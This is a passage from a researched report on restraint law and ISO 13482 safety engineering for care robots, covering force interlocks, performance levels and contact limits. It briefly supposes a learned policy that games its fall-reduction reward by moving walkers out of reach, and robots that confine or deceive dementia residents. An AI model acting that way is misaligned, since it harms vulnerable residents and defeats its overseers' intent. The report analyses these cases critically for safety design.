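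More severe restrictions can amount to a deprivation of liberty under Article 5 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which requires a formal legal procedure. From 2014, British courts followed the case of *Cheshire West*, which held that someone who lacked capacity to agree to their living arrangements was deprived of liberty if they were under continuous supervision and control and were not free to leave. A robot that watched a resident day and night and blocked the door would have come close to meeting this test by itself.

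On 2 June 2026, seven UK Supreme Court justices unanimously overruled *Cheshire West* in *A Reference by the Attorney General for Northern Ireland*. Courts must now weigh many factors, including the type, duration, effects and purpose of the restrictions, how carers impose them, and how normal the setting is. No single factor is decisive. The justices described the difference between restricting someone's movement and depriving them of liberty as one of degree. A robot that blocked a resident's door for one night would probably only be restricting movement, but a court might well find a deprivation of liberty if it did so every night for months while the resident kept trying to leave.

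The court also separated consent from legal capacity. A person who cannot legally decide where to live may still validly consent to their arrangements if they are aware of them and can communicate whether they are happy with them. Nobody may infer consent if there is serious doubt. Under the government's guidance on the ruling, *UK Supreme Court 2026 judgment on what constitutes a deprivation of liberty* (2026), attempts to leave and pushing staff away count as signs of objection, and compliance does not automatically mean consent. A robot's log of how often a resident tried to get past could therefore be useful evidence, but an empty log would prove little because the resident might have given up.

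The ruling will probably leave fewer people with the formal safeguards that come with a deprivation of liberty. Sales and Simler (2026), who wrote the judgment, cited an estimate that the old approach covered more than 400,000 people across the United Kingdom. Disability rights charities were alarmed, according to the International Bar Association's *UK Supreme Court judgment prompts alarm and concern for vulnerable people* (2026). Section 6 and the right to respect for private life under Article 8 still apply to people outside Article 5, but courts are still working out what Article 8 requires for them. Mental Capacity Law and Policy's *Article 8 protections after AGNI* (2026) discusses one such case, about twin sisters whose care did not deprive them of liberty.

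### Australia and Japan

Australia regulates "restrictive practices", a broader term than restraint. Its Aged Care Act 2024 came into force in November 2025. Primary Health Tasmania's training presentation *Aged care reform update* (2026) quotes the current definition, which covers any practice whose effect is to limit a person's rights or freedom of movement. The rules list five types: chemical, environmental, mechanical and physical restraint, and seclusion. Environmental restraint also depends on purpose, because it covers limits on a person's access to their surroundings or belongings only if the primary purpose is to influence their behaviour.

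The regulator's examples closely match the night-time case. They come from the Aged Care Quality and Safety Commission's *Overview of restrictive practices* (2021), which explains the earlier Act, but its definition of environmental restraint is almost word for word the current one. Putting a walking frame out of reach is environmental restraint. Moving someone physically to stop them going where they want to go is physical restraint, but catching them as they are about to fall is not. Leaving someone in a wheelchair with the brakes on, when they cannot move themselves, is mechanical restraint.

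Suppose a robot tidies a room at night and puts the resident's walker in a cupboard. The resident is stuck, but nobody was trying to influence their behaviour, so this is probably not environmental restraint in aged care, though it might still fall under the Act's general definition. The Government of South Australia's *Regulated restrictive practices* quotes a different rule for disability services, which defines environmental restraint as anything that restricts a person's free access to their environment, including items. That definition does not mention purpose, so the same tidying could be restraint in a disability home but not in a nursing home.

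Purpose is also hard to establish for a robot with a learned policy. Suppose engineers train a policy by rewarding it for reducing falls, and it learns to move walkers away from beds because people who stay in bed do not fall. Nobody told the robot to confine anyone, so a regulator may find no instruction that shows that purpose. A test based on effect avoids this problem because the regulator only has to show that the resident could not reach the walker.

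Australian aged care providers may use a restrictive practice only as a last resort to prevent harm, in the least restrictive form and for the shortest time. The Australian Department of Health's *Restrictive practices in aged care* explains that providers also need informed consent from the older person or, if that person lacks capacity, from a substitute decision-maker. Queensland University of Technology's factsheet *Restrictive Practices* (2025) lists emergencies as the only exception to the consent requirement.

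The 2024 Act also brought new requirements for care at home. Before it took effect, Inside Ageing's *What does the new Aged Care Act say* reported that home care providers would be able to use a restrictive practice only if the person's care plan included it. The plan must state when, how and for how long providers may use the practice. A robot could in principle load these limits for each person, which would be safer than using the same factory setting for everybody. It would still need a way to tell whether the circumstances in the plan had arisen.

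Japan bans physical restraint in care facilities except in an unavoidable emergency. The health ministry's guidance allows it only if three conditions hold: the life or body of the resident or somebody else is in imminent danger, there is no alternative, and the restraint is temporary. A robot that blocked a door until morning would almost certainly not meet them, because the restraint would not be very temporary and there would be an alternative if the robot could call a nurse who could come in time. A brief grip to stop somebody falling down the stairs could meet all three, if it counts as restraint at all.

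### Control without force

Care staff also control residents without holding them or locking doors. Christine Øye and Frode Jacobsen studied this in Norwegian nursing homes and called it informal restraint. *The use of deception in dementia-care robots* (Cox, Cheong and Ooi, 2023) reports that Øye and Jacobsen found staff distracted residents, told them white lies, persuaded or pressured them, made them offers and threatened them. For example, staff might show a resident photographs during a wash they would otherwise protest against, or threaten to send them back to their room.

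Øye and Jacobsen also described "grey-zone" restraint, such as seating a resident in a chair so deep and low that they cannot get up. The American guidance counts this as physical restraint, since it lists chairs that prevent a resident from rising. But staff may not see it that way. *Interdisciplinary Perspectives on Restraint Use in Aged Care* quotes an Australian focus group participant whose facilities all claimed to use no physical restraint, although the participant had found chairs pushed under tables and locked doors to outside areas. *Becoming restrained*, by Mwale, Northcott and colleagues, describes how hospital staff keep recorded restraint low by relabelling it as "safety measures" or "positional aids". A care home could easily record a robot that blocks doors as a fall-prevention aid.

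Some researchers define restraint even more broadly. *A mixed method study of an education intervention*, also from Norway, lists surveillance as a form of restraint. That definition might cover a robot that only watches the resident and calls staff. This seems too broad if the resident can walk about as freely as before. It makes more sense if the resident stays in bed because they know the robot is watching.

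The law is patchy on whether words count as restraint. *Restrictive practices*, from the Australian research centre ARIIA, says that informal restraint lacks clear regulation, and that redirecting a person or warning them about a danger is not restraint. But in England, threatening force to overcome someone's resistance is restraint. In Australia, keeping someone alone in a room to influence their behaviour is seclusion if they are led to believe that they may not leave, even when the door is open. A robot that tells a resident "You are not allowed out" could therefore be secluding them. Telling them that there is a cup of tea by the bed probably would not be seclusion, even though it could also keep them in the room.

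If there is no tea, the robot has lied. Dementia care staff commonly tell such lies, often out of kindness. *Care That Matters*, a study of nursing assistants, describes a resident who got dressed to leave the home and asked where her husband was. The assistant said he was at the cottage with their son, though her husband had died years before. Telling her the truth might have caused her fresh grief, and blocking the door might have frightened her.

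A robot that can hold a conversation could tell this story every night. Cox and colleagues point out that a lie may work less well each time it is repeated, so the robot would have to make up new ones, and it is unclear whether people would accept a robot that can do this. They also link some deception to a lack of staff time and suggest that grey-zone restraint would be less acceptable from a robot. Lack of time is a weaker excuse for a robot than for a nurse with twenty other residents to see, because the robot can walk with the resident to the toilet or wait until they are ready to go back to bed.

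A motor interlock would not prevent any of this, because the robot can confine someone without moving. A ban on confining people that covers only the robot's movements would leave out some of the most common ways of doing it.

### The knife drawer and the dignity of risk

The legal tests don't settle when a carer or a robot ought to step in. In *The Rights and Wrongs of Robot Care*, Sharkey and Sharkey imagine an elderly person opening a drawer full of sharp kitchen knives. It would be wrong for a carer to leap on the person and restrain them. If the person had a diagnosis of severe suicidal tendencies, the same action might be acceptable or even obligatory. For someone with dementia who is well enough to live at home, even a warning about the knives could be inappropriate and irritating.

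The cases differ in the person's history and state of mind, but the drawer, the knives and the carer's movements could be identical in each. No rule about force or position could therefore separate the right intervention from the wrong one. This does not settle whether a machine could learn to judge such cases.

Sharkey and Sharkey accept that it would sometimes be hard to object to a robot intervening, for instance to stop somebody walking into heavy traffic. But they doubt that a robot could reliably classify danger, and they fear that allowing such interventions would lead to robots taking alcohol away from an older person who might get drunk and fall. Robots were much worse at interpreting their surroundings when they wrote, so their doubt about classification is now somewhat weaker. Their other objection is that carers must follow legal procedures to restrict someone's liberty, and a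 robot that keeps people out of parts of their own home could amount to imprisonment without trial. This objection applies even to a robot that always judges danger correctly, because it would still bypass those procedures.

Disability advocates also object on the grounds of what they call the dignity of risk. The American writer Robert Perske popularised the phrase in 1972, when he argued that overprotection can deny people with intellectual disabilities a normal life. Taking ordinary risks is part of running one's own life, and disabled people have the same claim to it as everyone else. A competent adult who uses a wheelchair-mounted arm may want to drink whisky or very hot tea. If the arm will not lift the cup, the user loses a choice that other people make with their own hands, and may have no other way to drink.

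The law largely supports the advocates when users are competent. Section 6 does not protect someone who restrains a person with capacity to make the decision. Residents of American nursing homes may refuse restraint and may withdraw their consent to it at any time. A robot arm that does not lift a cup when told to is probably not restraining the user in the legal sense, but it still overrides the user's decision, and the ethical objection applies equally.

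The usual reply is that carers have a duty to keep people from harm. This is convincing when the person does not understand the danger and there is no time to ask, as with the confused resident and the traffic, but much less so for falls. According to the American guidance, there is no evidence that physical restraints, including bed rails and position alarms, prevent or reduce falls, and people who fall while restrained often suffer worse injuries. Mwale and colleagues found little evidence that restrictive practices improve the safety of people with dementia in hospital, and some evidence that they increase distress. This research concerns older methods, and a robot that catches someone and lets go at once might do better. The duty of care may therefore support a robot that catches people and calls for help, but it gives little support to one that blocks the door.

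The dispute is hardest to settle when nobody knows whether the person has capacity, and nobody is likely to assess it at two in the morning. English law presumes that adults have capacity unless there is evidence that they lack it. A robot that followed this presumption would let some confused people walk into danger, but ignoring it would mean confining people who had the right to leave the room. The presumption seems right when a resident wants to go to the toilet, because otherwise they might be confined every night, but it is much harder to defend when the door opens onto a busy road.

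## What does ISO 13482 require, and how does an interlock meet it?

ISO 13482 is mainly about injury. None of its clause headings concerns a person's freedom to move, so a robot that blocks a bedroom door until morning could probably comply. The standard is much more useful in the dressing case, where the danger is a bent thumb or a wrenched shoulder. For hazards like these, ISO gives manufacturers an order in which to apply safety measures and a way to work out how reliable each interlock must be.

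### Design first, warn last

The manufacturer first sets the robot's limits, meaning where it will work, who will use it and what for. The manufacturer then lists the hazards and estimates the risk of each. Under ISO's guidance, the estimate depends on how serious the injury would be, how often people face the hazard, how likely the hazardous event is, and whether a person could get out of the way. These factors give a number from 1 to 6, with 5 and 6 counting as high risk. The manufacturer decides how high a number is acceptable and normally has to justify the choice.

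If a risk is too high, ISO prescribes three steps. The manufacturer must first try to design the hazard out, for instance by choosing a motor too weak to injure anyone. If design cannot reduce the risk enough, the manufacturer adds safeguards such as interlocks. The manufacturer may turn to warnings and instructions only after these two steps. After each round of measures, the manufacturer estimates the risk again and checks for new hazards the measures have created.

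This order comes from ISO 12100, ISO's general standard for machinery. The patient lift that tipped over in 2018 is a good argument for it, because a warning against locking the wheels apparently failed. A designer following this order would first ask whether the lift needs wheel locks at all, and would consider a switch before relying on a label.

ISO's guidance applies the method to the 150-kilogram fetching robot for older people's homes. The robot's limits rule out steps, slopes of 5 degrees or more, and hazardous objects such as knives and anything very hot or burning. Setting such limits removes whole groups of hazards before anyone designs a safeguard, but only if the household or the robot keeps to them. The ban on knives, for example, works only if the household never asks for one or the robot can distinguish knives from other objects.

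Design can reduce some of the remaining hazards. At its top speed of 1 metre per second, the robot has 75 joules of kinetic energy (half its mass times the square of its speed), about as much as a 7.6-kilogram weight that has fallen one metre. Halving the robot's weight would halve that energy, and halving its speed would cut it to about 19 joules. The gripper can lift only 2 kilograms, so the robot could not lift a person out of bed even if its software commanded it to. But the wheels can still drive the robot into somebody, and that hazard needs a safeguard.

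### Wrong decisions

Clause 5.12 of the standard deals with hazards from "incorrect autonomous decisions and actions". For example, if someone asks the fetching robot for a glass of water and it pours drain cleaner, the person could die even though the motors, brakes and sensors all worked properly.

ISO expects the manufacturer to judge carefully which decisions a robot can make by itself without an unacceptable risk of harm. The measures to reduce that risk follow the same order as for any other hazard. For example, a designer could first restrict the robot to pouring from bottles with a tag that the household attaches only to drinks. The designer could then add a separate tag reader that blocks pouring if it finds no tag, and finally use the manual to tell the household to lock cleaning products away.

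In 2019 ISO described the autonomy of personal care robots as "still considerably low" and expected this clause to expand as robots made more complex decisions. But the clause takes up about a page in both the 2014 edition and the 2024 draft of the second edition, even though companies are now preparing to sell home humanoids. One page leaves little room to explain how a manufacturer could show that a learned policy makes good enough decisions.

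### Stopping, speed, force and space

Clause 6 covers the robot's safety functions, which are control functions whose failure would immediately increase the risk of injury. ISO lists functions that stop the robot, keep it within a permitted space, limit its speed, sense its surroundings, keep it upright and limit the force it applies. It also lists one for singularities, which are arm positions where a small movement of the hand requires a joint to move very fast.

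The simplest response to a person who comes too close is a protective stop, which automatically halts the robot when it passes a safety limit. If it relied only on these stops, a robot that shares a small flat with its user would spend much of the day standing still. ISO therefore accepts alternatives, such as a robot that adjusts its speed to the distance and relative speed of whatever is nearby. If the fetching robot's brakes slow it by 2 metres per second every second, it needs 25 centimetres to stop from full speed but only about 6 centimetres from half speed. It could pass an armchair slowly at a distance that would be unsafe at full speed.

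Force control matters most for intended contact, such as dressing, but the standard gives no agreed figure for how much force is too much. ISO noted in 2014 that no complete, internationally recognised data existed on pain or injury limits for impacts, and it left fuller figures for groups such as older people to future editions. NSAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), from the Irish standards body, lists a separate ISO project, then at an early stage, on biomechanical thresholds for physical contact. For now, the manufacturer of a dressing robot has to choose the force limit for pulling on a sleeve and justify it.

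### How reliable must a safety function be?

Once the manufacturer has chosen a limit, ISO 13482 gives a method for deciding how reliably the robot must keep to it. It grades each safety function by performance level (PL), from a to e, using a separate standard for control systems, ISO 13849-1. The level depends on how often the function fails dangerously, meaning it would no longer act when needed. The last column below converts the highest failure rate allowed at each level into years of non-stop operation.

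| Level | Dangerous failures per hour | At worst, one failure in about |
|---|---|---|
| a | 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻⁴ | 1 year |
| b | 3 × 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ | 11 years |
| c | 10⁻⁶ to 3 × 10⁻⁶ | 38 years |
| d | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ | 114 years |
| e | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ | 1,140 years |

Even 114 years may not be long enough if there are many robots. Suppose 10,000 dressing robots each work for an hour a day, or 3.65 million hours a year. Together they would have between three and four dangerous failures a year at the worst rate that level d allows, and about one every three years at the worst rate for level e. A failure hurts someone only if the robot also pulls too hard before anyone notices the fault, so injuries would be rarer than dangerous failures.

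The manufacturer finds the required level by answering three questions in a risk graph. The first is whether the likely injury is slight and normally reversible (S1) or serious and normally irreversible (S2). The second is whether people face the hazard seldom or briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2). The third is whether they could avoid the harm (P1) or could hardly do so (P2). The least dangerous combination, S1, F1 and P1, requires level a.

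In the dressing case, a hard pull could tear a stiff shoulder and leave permanent damage, so the injury is S2. The robot touches the person throughout the task, so exposure is F2. The person cannot move their arms or lean away, so avoidance is P2, and the graph gives level e. If they could pull their arm away, avoidance would be P1, and the graph would give level d. Because the required level depends on who is in the wheelchair, a manufacturer who sells one model to both kinds of user would need level e.

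The consultancy IBF Solutions notes that ISO's earlier standards for industrial robots required level d for all safety functions. A robot that dresses paralysed people would therefore need a more reliable force limit than a factory robot did under the old rules. This seems right, because a healthy factory worker can usually step back.

The answers can be disputed, though. A manufacturer might claim that the worst likely injury is a sprained thumb, which heals, and choose S1 instead of S2. The graph then gives level c for the same person, and the highest permitted failure rate is 30 times that of level e. Manufacturers may also go down one level if they can show that the hazardous event is unlikely, but that would be hard to show for a cuff catching on a thumb.

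ISO recommends levels for typical functions of typical robots, but warns in its guidance that these do not replace the manufacturer's own assessment. The manufacturer may choose a lower level if it documents substantial reasons. An outsider checking a dressing robot should therefore read the reasons given for S, F and P before looking at the letter on the certificate.

A high performance level also does not mean that the limit is right. If the designers set the force limit at twice what an old person's shoulder can bear, a level e interlock will reliably enforce that limit, but the robot can still injure the person.

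### A force interlock from sensor to brake

Suppose the designers decide that the arm must stop when the pull on the sleeve passes 30 newtons, roughly the weight of a three-litre bottle of water. The figure is only illustrative.

The interlock starts with a force sensor in the robot's wrist. The sensor contains two sets of thin metal strips that bend slightly under load, which changes their electrical resistance. Each set has its own wiring and processor. Many times a second, each processor compares its reading with the 30-newton limit and with the other processor's reading. It triggers a stop if its reading exceeds the limit or if the two readings disagree, since a disagreement means that one set is faulty.

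Each processor controls its own switch in the circuit that powers the arm's motors, and opening either switch cuts the power. A spring presses the joint's brake shut, and an electromagnet holds it open while the arm moves. When the power is cut, the magnet lets go and the spring closes the brake, which stops the joint. A broken wire or a flat battery has the same effect, so most simple faults stop the arm rather than leave it unprotected.

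The policy has no connection to these switches. It can command a stronger pull, but it cannot keep the power on once the processors have cut it. After a stop, somebody has to restart the robot deliberately, because otherwise it might start pulling again as soon as the force dropped.

LG Electronics built a similar separate safety controller for delivery and guide robots. According to Park's *LG Electronics Obtains International Standard Certification for Mobile Robot Safety Controller*, it was the first such module made only for mobile service robots to be certified to ISO 13849-1. A manufacturer that can buy a certified controller does not have to develop and certify its own, which matters for small companies.

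No interlock acts instantly. If the arm moves at 0.1 metres per second and the force rises by 10 newtons for every centimetre of travel, a delay of a tenth of a second lets the pull exceed a 30-newton limit and reach about 40 newtons. At three times the speed, it reaches about 60. The force limit therefore works only with a speed limit, or with a threshold low enough to allow for the delay.

The second channel greatly reduces the risk from random faults. Suppose each channel fails dangerously once in a million hours, and a self-test every 24 hours finds any fault. If the channels fail independently, both will fail on the same day at a rate of about 2.4 × 10⁻¹¹ per hour, far below the limit for level e. But both channels are in the same wrist, so a knock or a spilled drink could damage both. If only 2 per cent of failures affect both channels, the rate rises about 800 times, to 2 × 10⁻⁸ per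 hour. This is still within level e, but nearly all of the remaining risk comes from shared causes, so adding a third identical channel in the same wrist would help very little. A different kind of sensor in another place, such as one that measures the current in the shoulder motor, would probably help more.

The designers must also choose whether the motors keep power after a stop. In ISO (2023), stops in categories 0 and 1 end with the power off, while a category 2 stop leaves the motors on. The arm described here makes a category 0 stop, because the interlock cuts the power at once. The brake then holds the sleeve tight around the bent thumb, so the stop itself may cause harm.

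### What happens when interlocks are missing or bypassed

The best-known example used to argue for separate interlocks is the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine made by Atomic Energy of Canada Limited (AECL) that could treat patients with electrons or X-rays. X-ray treatment needed a much stronger electron beam, with a metal target in its path to turn the electrons into X-rays. If the strong beam came on without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. An earlier model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. For the Therac-25, AECL relied mostly on software.

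Between June 1985 and January 1987, six patients received massive overdoses, and at least three died as a result. In Texas, an operator selected X-rays by mistake and corrected the entry within a few seconds, but the software was still setting the machine's magnets and missed the change. A counter that returned to zero on every 256th pass through a routine caused the last accident, in Washington State. Whenever the counter was zero, the software skipped its check on the position of the equipment in the beam.

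Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner, who published the standard investigation of the accidents in 1993, reported that the Therac-20 had also contained the first of these errors. There, the error only blew fuses, because a separate hardware interlock stopped the beam. The interlock protected patients from a fault nobody knew about, but it also helped hide the fault, since people replaced the fuses without finding out why they kept blowing. A care robot should therefore record each time its interlock acts, and somebody should read the record. If the force interlock stops the arm every morning at the same point in the sleeve, something is probably wrong with the policy.

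AECL's safety analysis had given a probability of 4 × 10⁻⁹ that the computer would select the wrong mode, without any apparent justification. The figure was meaningless, even though it looks better than performance level e. Failure rates for switches and brakes come from testing large numbers of similar parts, whereas a programming error is present in every copy of the software from the first day. An interlock can still contain software. The two processors in the wrist run programs short enough for engineers to check every path, which they cannot do for a large neural network.

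People also switch interlocks off. In a survey that Germany's federation of accident insurers published in 2006, safety specialists estimated that workers bypassed about 37 per cent of the protective devices on metalworking machines, permanently or from time to time. The figure did not come from inspections and may have changed since. The usual reasons were that the guard slowed the work, blocked the view, or made it impossible to set up the machine or clear a jam.

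Care workers and families would have similar reasons to turn an interlock off. Suppose a dressing robot puts on eight garments a day, and its force interlock stops it needlessly on one garment in ten. The user would be left half-dressed on most days, waiting for someone to restart the arm. A daughter who has to leave for work might well look for a way to turn the interlock off, and if she found one, it would no longer protect the user, whatever its performance level.

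Engineers can make an interlock harder to bypass. They can hide the switches, fix them with screws that need a special tool, and use coded parts so that a magnet or a piece of tape will not fool the sensor. They can also program the interlock to check that its readings are plausible. A force sensor that reads exactly zero while the robot pulls a sleeve over an elbow is probably disconnected, and the interlock can then keep the robot from starting the next garment. The 2024 draft's requirements incorporate ISO 14119, the ISO standard for interlocks on machine guards, which contains measures against bypassing.

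The more promising response to bypassing is to remove the reason for it. The arm could slow down at 20 newtons, so that it seldom reaches 30. It could also have a slow mode for awkward clothes, with the interlock still on. During trials in real homes, designers could measure how often the interlock stops the robot needlessly, and treat a high rate as a safety problem. Only making the interlock harder to bypass could make an emergency worse, because a carer may need to move the arm by hand to free somebody. The 2024 draft has a clause on moving the robot in emergencies, which is missing from the 2014 edition's list of clauses.

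Both replies assume that the interlock measures the right thing, which the door interlock in the 2019 industrial accident did not.

### Robots outside the standard

Many of the care robots that could do the most harm, such as those that move patients between bed and wheelchair, count as medical, so ISO 13482 does not cover them. Their manufacturers must follow medical device rules instead, including the IEC 60601 series for medical electrical equipment. ISO notes that the principles of ISO 13482 can still be useful for the robots it excludes, but applying them is voluntary.

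A household robot can also end up being used for medical tasks after it is sold. If a company changes the software so that the robot can do a medical task, ISO's guidance calls for that company to carry out a new risk assessment. If a family asks a robot designed to fetch things to help a grandfather out of bed, without changing its software, ISO would treat this as misuse. The manufacturer has to consider such misuse in advance if it is reasonably foreseeable, as this surely is. The weak gripper on the 150-kilogram robot partly addresses this risk, although the grandfather might still lean on the arm and fall.

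General-purpose humanoids make this harder because they are sold on their ability to learn new tasks. A manufacturer can state that its humanoid is not for lifting people, but if the robot is strong enough to try, the statement is only a warning, and ISO ranks warnings last among ways to reduce risk. A load limit would be more convincing, but it would also prevent the robot from carrying heavy shopping, so manufacturers may be reluctant to fit one.

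### The second edition

*ISO/PWI 13482*, from the British standards body BSI, gave three reasons for revising the standard. There was little experience of service robots in 2014, the first edition paid too little attention to the hazards of particular types of robot, and some of its requirements didn't match the parts that manufacturers could buy. *On the Safety of Mobile Robots Serving in Public Spaces* (Salvini, Paez Granados and Billard, 2021) had identified gaps in the first edition and called for a new standard for robots in public places.

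The revision has been slow. ISO held a vote on a draft between August and November 2024 and registered the final draft for approval in July 2025. ISO and the German standards body DIN, in *Robotics*, still listed it as a final draft in June 2026, but the test house Intertek was already advertising a webinar on "the updated EN ISO 13482:2026 standard" in *Service Robots, EN ISO 13482 & UL 3300*. A buyer who sees that number on a brochure should check whether ISO has published the edition and which text the robot's maker used.

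Once the European Union has cited the European version of an ISO standard in its Official Journal, a manufacturer who follows that voluntary standard can presume that its product meets the legal requirements the standard covers. The timing matters because the EU's new Machinery Regulation replaces the old directive on 20 January 2027, with no transition period. The 2024 draft has annexes that link it to both laws. Official reviewers must assess each standard before the EU cites it, and NSAI reports that they found 198 of 243 submissions non-compliant in the year to March 2025, which caused delays. These figures are not specific to robots, so they may or may not explain the wait for ISO 13482.

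The new edition covers professional as well as personal use. ISO has removed the clauses on person carriers, and the draft has no requirements for transporting people, so the gap around lifting and carrying would widen. The draft also adds clauses on cyber security, which matters for interlocks because an intruder could change a force limit remotely, without physically tampering with the robot.

The draft covers wearable robots in much more detail than before. It has separate clauses on putting the robot on and taking it off, on assistance that pushes a joint beyond its range, and on motion that is out of step with the wearer's. These hazards resemble the fit problems that have injured exoskeleton users. However, many of those users wore medical exoskeletons, which the standard still does not cover.

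The first edition recommends performance levels for typical robots. The draft puts performance requirements for safety functions in an annex that ISO labels "normative", so a manufacturer must meet them to claim conformity. This may be the most important change for interlocks. It should make it harder to justify lowering a dressing robot's required level from e to c, though the manufacturer would still have to estimate the severity and probability of harm and the chance of avoiding it.

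Jae-Seong Lee, a technology policy researcher at South Korea's Electronics and Telecommunications Research Institute, thinks the revision misses the main problem. In IEEE Spectrum's *Home Robot Safety Is All About Relationships* (2026), Lee argued that safety in the home depends on how the robot and the person change each other's behaviour, so it is not a fixed property of the robot. ISO acknowledges such hazards, including unpredictable behaviour, but in Lee's view it sets no binding criteria or test methods for them and has no way to enforce any. Makers cannot avoid the problem by restricting robots to tidy rooms and healthy adults, because a home robot has to cope with children, visitors, pets and clutter.

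The 2024 draft has verification and validation sections for most of its hazards, and its annexes include an example of how to evaluate braking distance. The introduction to the interview therefore goes too far when it states that the update does not set limits or propose testing methods. Enforcement is also a job for regulators and courts, not a standards body. Lee's narrower point holds up better, because a braking distance test doesn't measure how a frightened person will react to the robot.

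In the dressing case, the person's muscles might tighten when the sleeve pulls. The policy might respond to the resistance by pulling harder, which would tighten the muscles further. A 30-newton interlock would stop the pulling when the force reached that limit, whatever the cause. But the person might still go through the same painful struggle every morning at forces below the limit. To prevent that, manufacturers would have to test the robot with people whose muscles behave this way.

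Lee also asks whose gait and whose idea of acceptable risk should set the baseline, and argues that older adults are not systematically represented in the groups that write the standard. The 2024 draft offers some support for this concern. It relies on other machinery standards for figures such as how fast people approach a hazard. In a footnote, ISO tells manufacturers to consider whether those figures suit older people and children, but leaves each manufacturer to solve the problem if they don't.

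Research is unlikely to fill the gap quickly. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025) reviewed 121 studies and found that most concentrated on physical safety, with less work on standards or on social and ethical questions. Fixed interlocks are strongest at physical safety. For a person who cannot pull away, a force limit at level e would be a large improvement over a learned policy alone, even if the limit is only roughly right.

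## Which prohibitions can be fixed limits, and when is stopping unsafe?

A fixed interlock can enforce a ban only if a sensor can measure what the ban depends on. The table starts with bans that need only a measurement and ends with bans that need a judgement about consent, purpose and circumstances.

| Ban | What the robot must know | Can a fixed limit enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Do not enter a forbidden zone | Its own position | Yes |
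| Do not lift without two workers | Whether two people are holding down their buttons | Yes |
| Do not move fast near people | Its speed and the distance to the nearest person | Yes, if its sensors detect people reliably |
| Do not press or pull too hard | The contact force and the body part | Yes, once somebody has chosen the number |
| Do not bend a joint too far | The angle of the person's joint and how far it can safely go | Partly, because the robot measures its own joints |
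| Do not continue if the person refuses | Whether a word, a turned head or a stiff arm means "no" | Only for a clear signal, such as a stop button |
| Do not restrain anyone | Whether the person wants to move, why the robot is in the way and what else it could do | Only in part, through rules such as "never park in a doorway" |
| Do not deceive or threaten anyone | What is true and how the person will understand it | No |

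Limits on a person's joint range are hard to enforce. After a stroke, a person's shoulder may hurt when the arm rises above the horizontal. The robot knows the angle of its own elbow, but it has to estimate the person's shoulder angle from a camera, and the sleeve may hide the arm. A therapist could instead set a maximum height to which the robot may raise the person's hand. This turns the limit into a forbidden zone, which is easier to enforce but works only while the person sits at the height the therapist assumed.

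Refusal is harder still, because a person who turns their head away from a spoon may be full or just looking at the television. Someone with dementia may push a jumper away and be glad of it five minutes later. A stop button handles the clearest cases, but the person in the dressing case cannot move their arms, so they would need a switch beside the head or a spoken word that always stops the robot.

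Designers can often replace a condition they cannot measure with one they can. "Never stop within a metre of a door" is a crude substitute for "do not confine anyone". It would prevent the robot from blocking the door in the night-time case, but the robot could still trap the resident between the bed and the wall. It would also forbid useful actions such as holding the door open. Such a rule is worth having if following it in the wrong situation does little harm. Withdrawing the spoon too readily slows dinner, but a robot that lets go whenever somebody pushes against it could drop them on the stairs.

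### Intended and unintended contact

ISO's *Robots and robotic devices* (2014), the first edition of ISO 13482, defines unintended contact as unplanned touching while the robot performs its task. In the dressing case, the robot intentionally touches the person when its fingers brush the forearm as they draw up the sleeve. Contact is unintended if its elbow presses on the person's chest while it reaches for the collar. The two kinds of contact need different limits, because intended contact should be comfortable every day, while the limit for a rare accident may only have to prevent injury.

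A threshold on force can work well for intended contact. *Towards Physical Human-Robot Interaction using Force Support for Nursing Care Bed Activities*, by Kowalski, Gliesche and colleagues, describes an earlier robot that wiped a person's arm, following its contour while keeping the force below a threshold. But a single sensor may not be able to distinguish intended from unintended contact. A wrist sensor would register the pull on the sleeve but could miss the elbow on the chest, because that force reaches the robot's arm above the wrist. Sensors in the arm's joints would help, since a push anywhere along the arm changes the turning force on at least some joints.

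### Limits borrowed from factories

The best-known contact limits are for industrial robots that work beside people. ISO published them in 2016 in the technical specification ISO/TS 15066, and they are now part of ISO 10218-2:2025. According to OEM Magazine's *ISO Publishes New Industrial Robot Safety Standards*, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218 was the first since 2011.

Kowalski and colleagues list the older specification's force limits for 13 body regions. The limits range from 65 newtons for the face to 220 for the thighs, with 110 for the abdomen, 140 for the chest and hands, 150 for the upper arms and 210 for the back. A fixed interlock that cannot detect which part of the body the robot is touching would have to apply the face limit everywhere.

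The specification also sets pressure limits, based on tests at the University of Mainz in which researchers pressed a probe against 100 healthy adults until it began to hurt. Healthy adults were a reasonable choice for a factory but are a poor guide to a 90-year-old with thin skin and brittle bones. According to ISO, Part 1 of the 2025 standard does not apply where the public, people of all ages or non-working adults have access. Kowalski and colleagues knew of no limits made for deliberate contact in care and regarded the factory limits as a stopgap.

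Better data have been slow to arrive. In the introduction to its 2014 standard, ISO wrote that future editions "might" include fuller figures for groups such as elderly people. In a later note, it wrote that researchers were already working on the figures, which "will be included". But the 2024 draft still leaves the question of older people to manufacturers. The 2014 edition requires a manufacturer who borrows a number to validate that it is appropriate, so copying the 140-newton hand limit for a frail person without further evidence would not meet the standard.

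A limit on how hard the robot presses would not protect frail skin from sideways drag. Older skin is thinner and its layers are less firmly attached, so a drag that would not mark a younger person can tear it. Skin also varies in stiffness. Kowalski and colleagues cite values from 5 kilopascals to 140 megapascals, a 28,000-fold range, though differences in how researchers measured it probably explain part of that.

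Bone strength also varies from person to person. The exoskeleton user who broke both heel bones had an average heel load of about 36 per cent of body weight. For a 60-kilogram person that is about 210 newtons, the same as the factory limit for the calves. The heel and the calf are different, but the comparison suggests that a force within the factory range could break a bone in some of the people who most need a robot's help.

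Manufacturers can test a robot on artificial tissue instead of people. In 2020 ISO published test methods for personal care robots, including one for measuring the force of intended and unintended contact and one for detecting damage to surrogate skin. But few laboratories could run such tests, and ISO had not been able to compare results between laboratories. It advised users to apply the methods with care.

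Tests with dummies can also give misleading results. Kowalski and colleagues measured the forces under a caregiver's feet while the caregiver moved a person and a dummy, each weighing about 80 kilograms, towards the head of a bed, five times each. The average force was 1.28 times as high for the dummy as for the person in turns towards the caregiver, and 2.74 times as high in turns away. A force limit just high enough for a robot to turn the dummy might therefore be much higher than a real person requires.

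### From a force limit to a speed limit

The 150-kilogram fetching robot has 75 joules of kinetic energy at 1 metre per second and about 19 at half that speed. How much of this energy goes into a person's body in a collision depends on which part of the body the robot hits and whether that part can move away.

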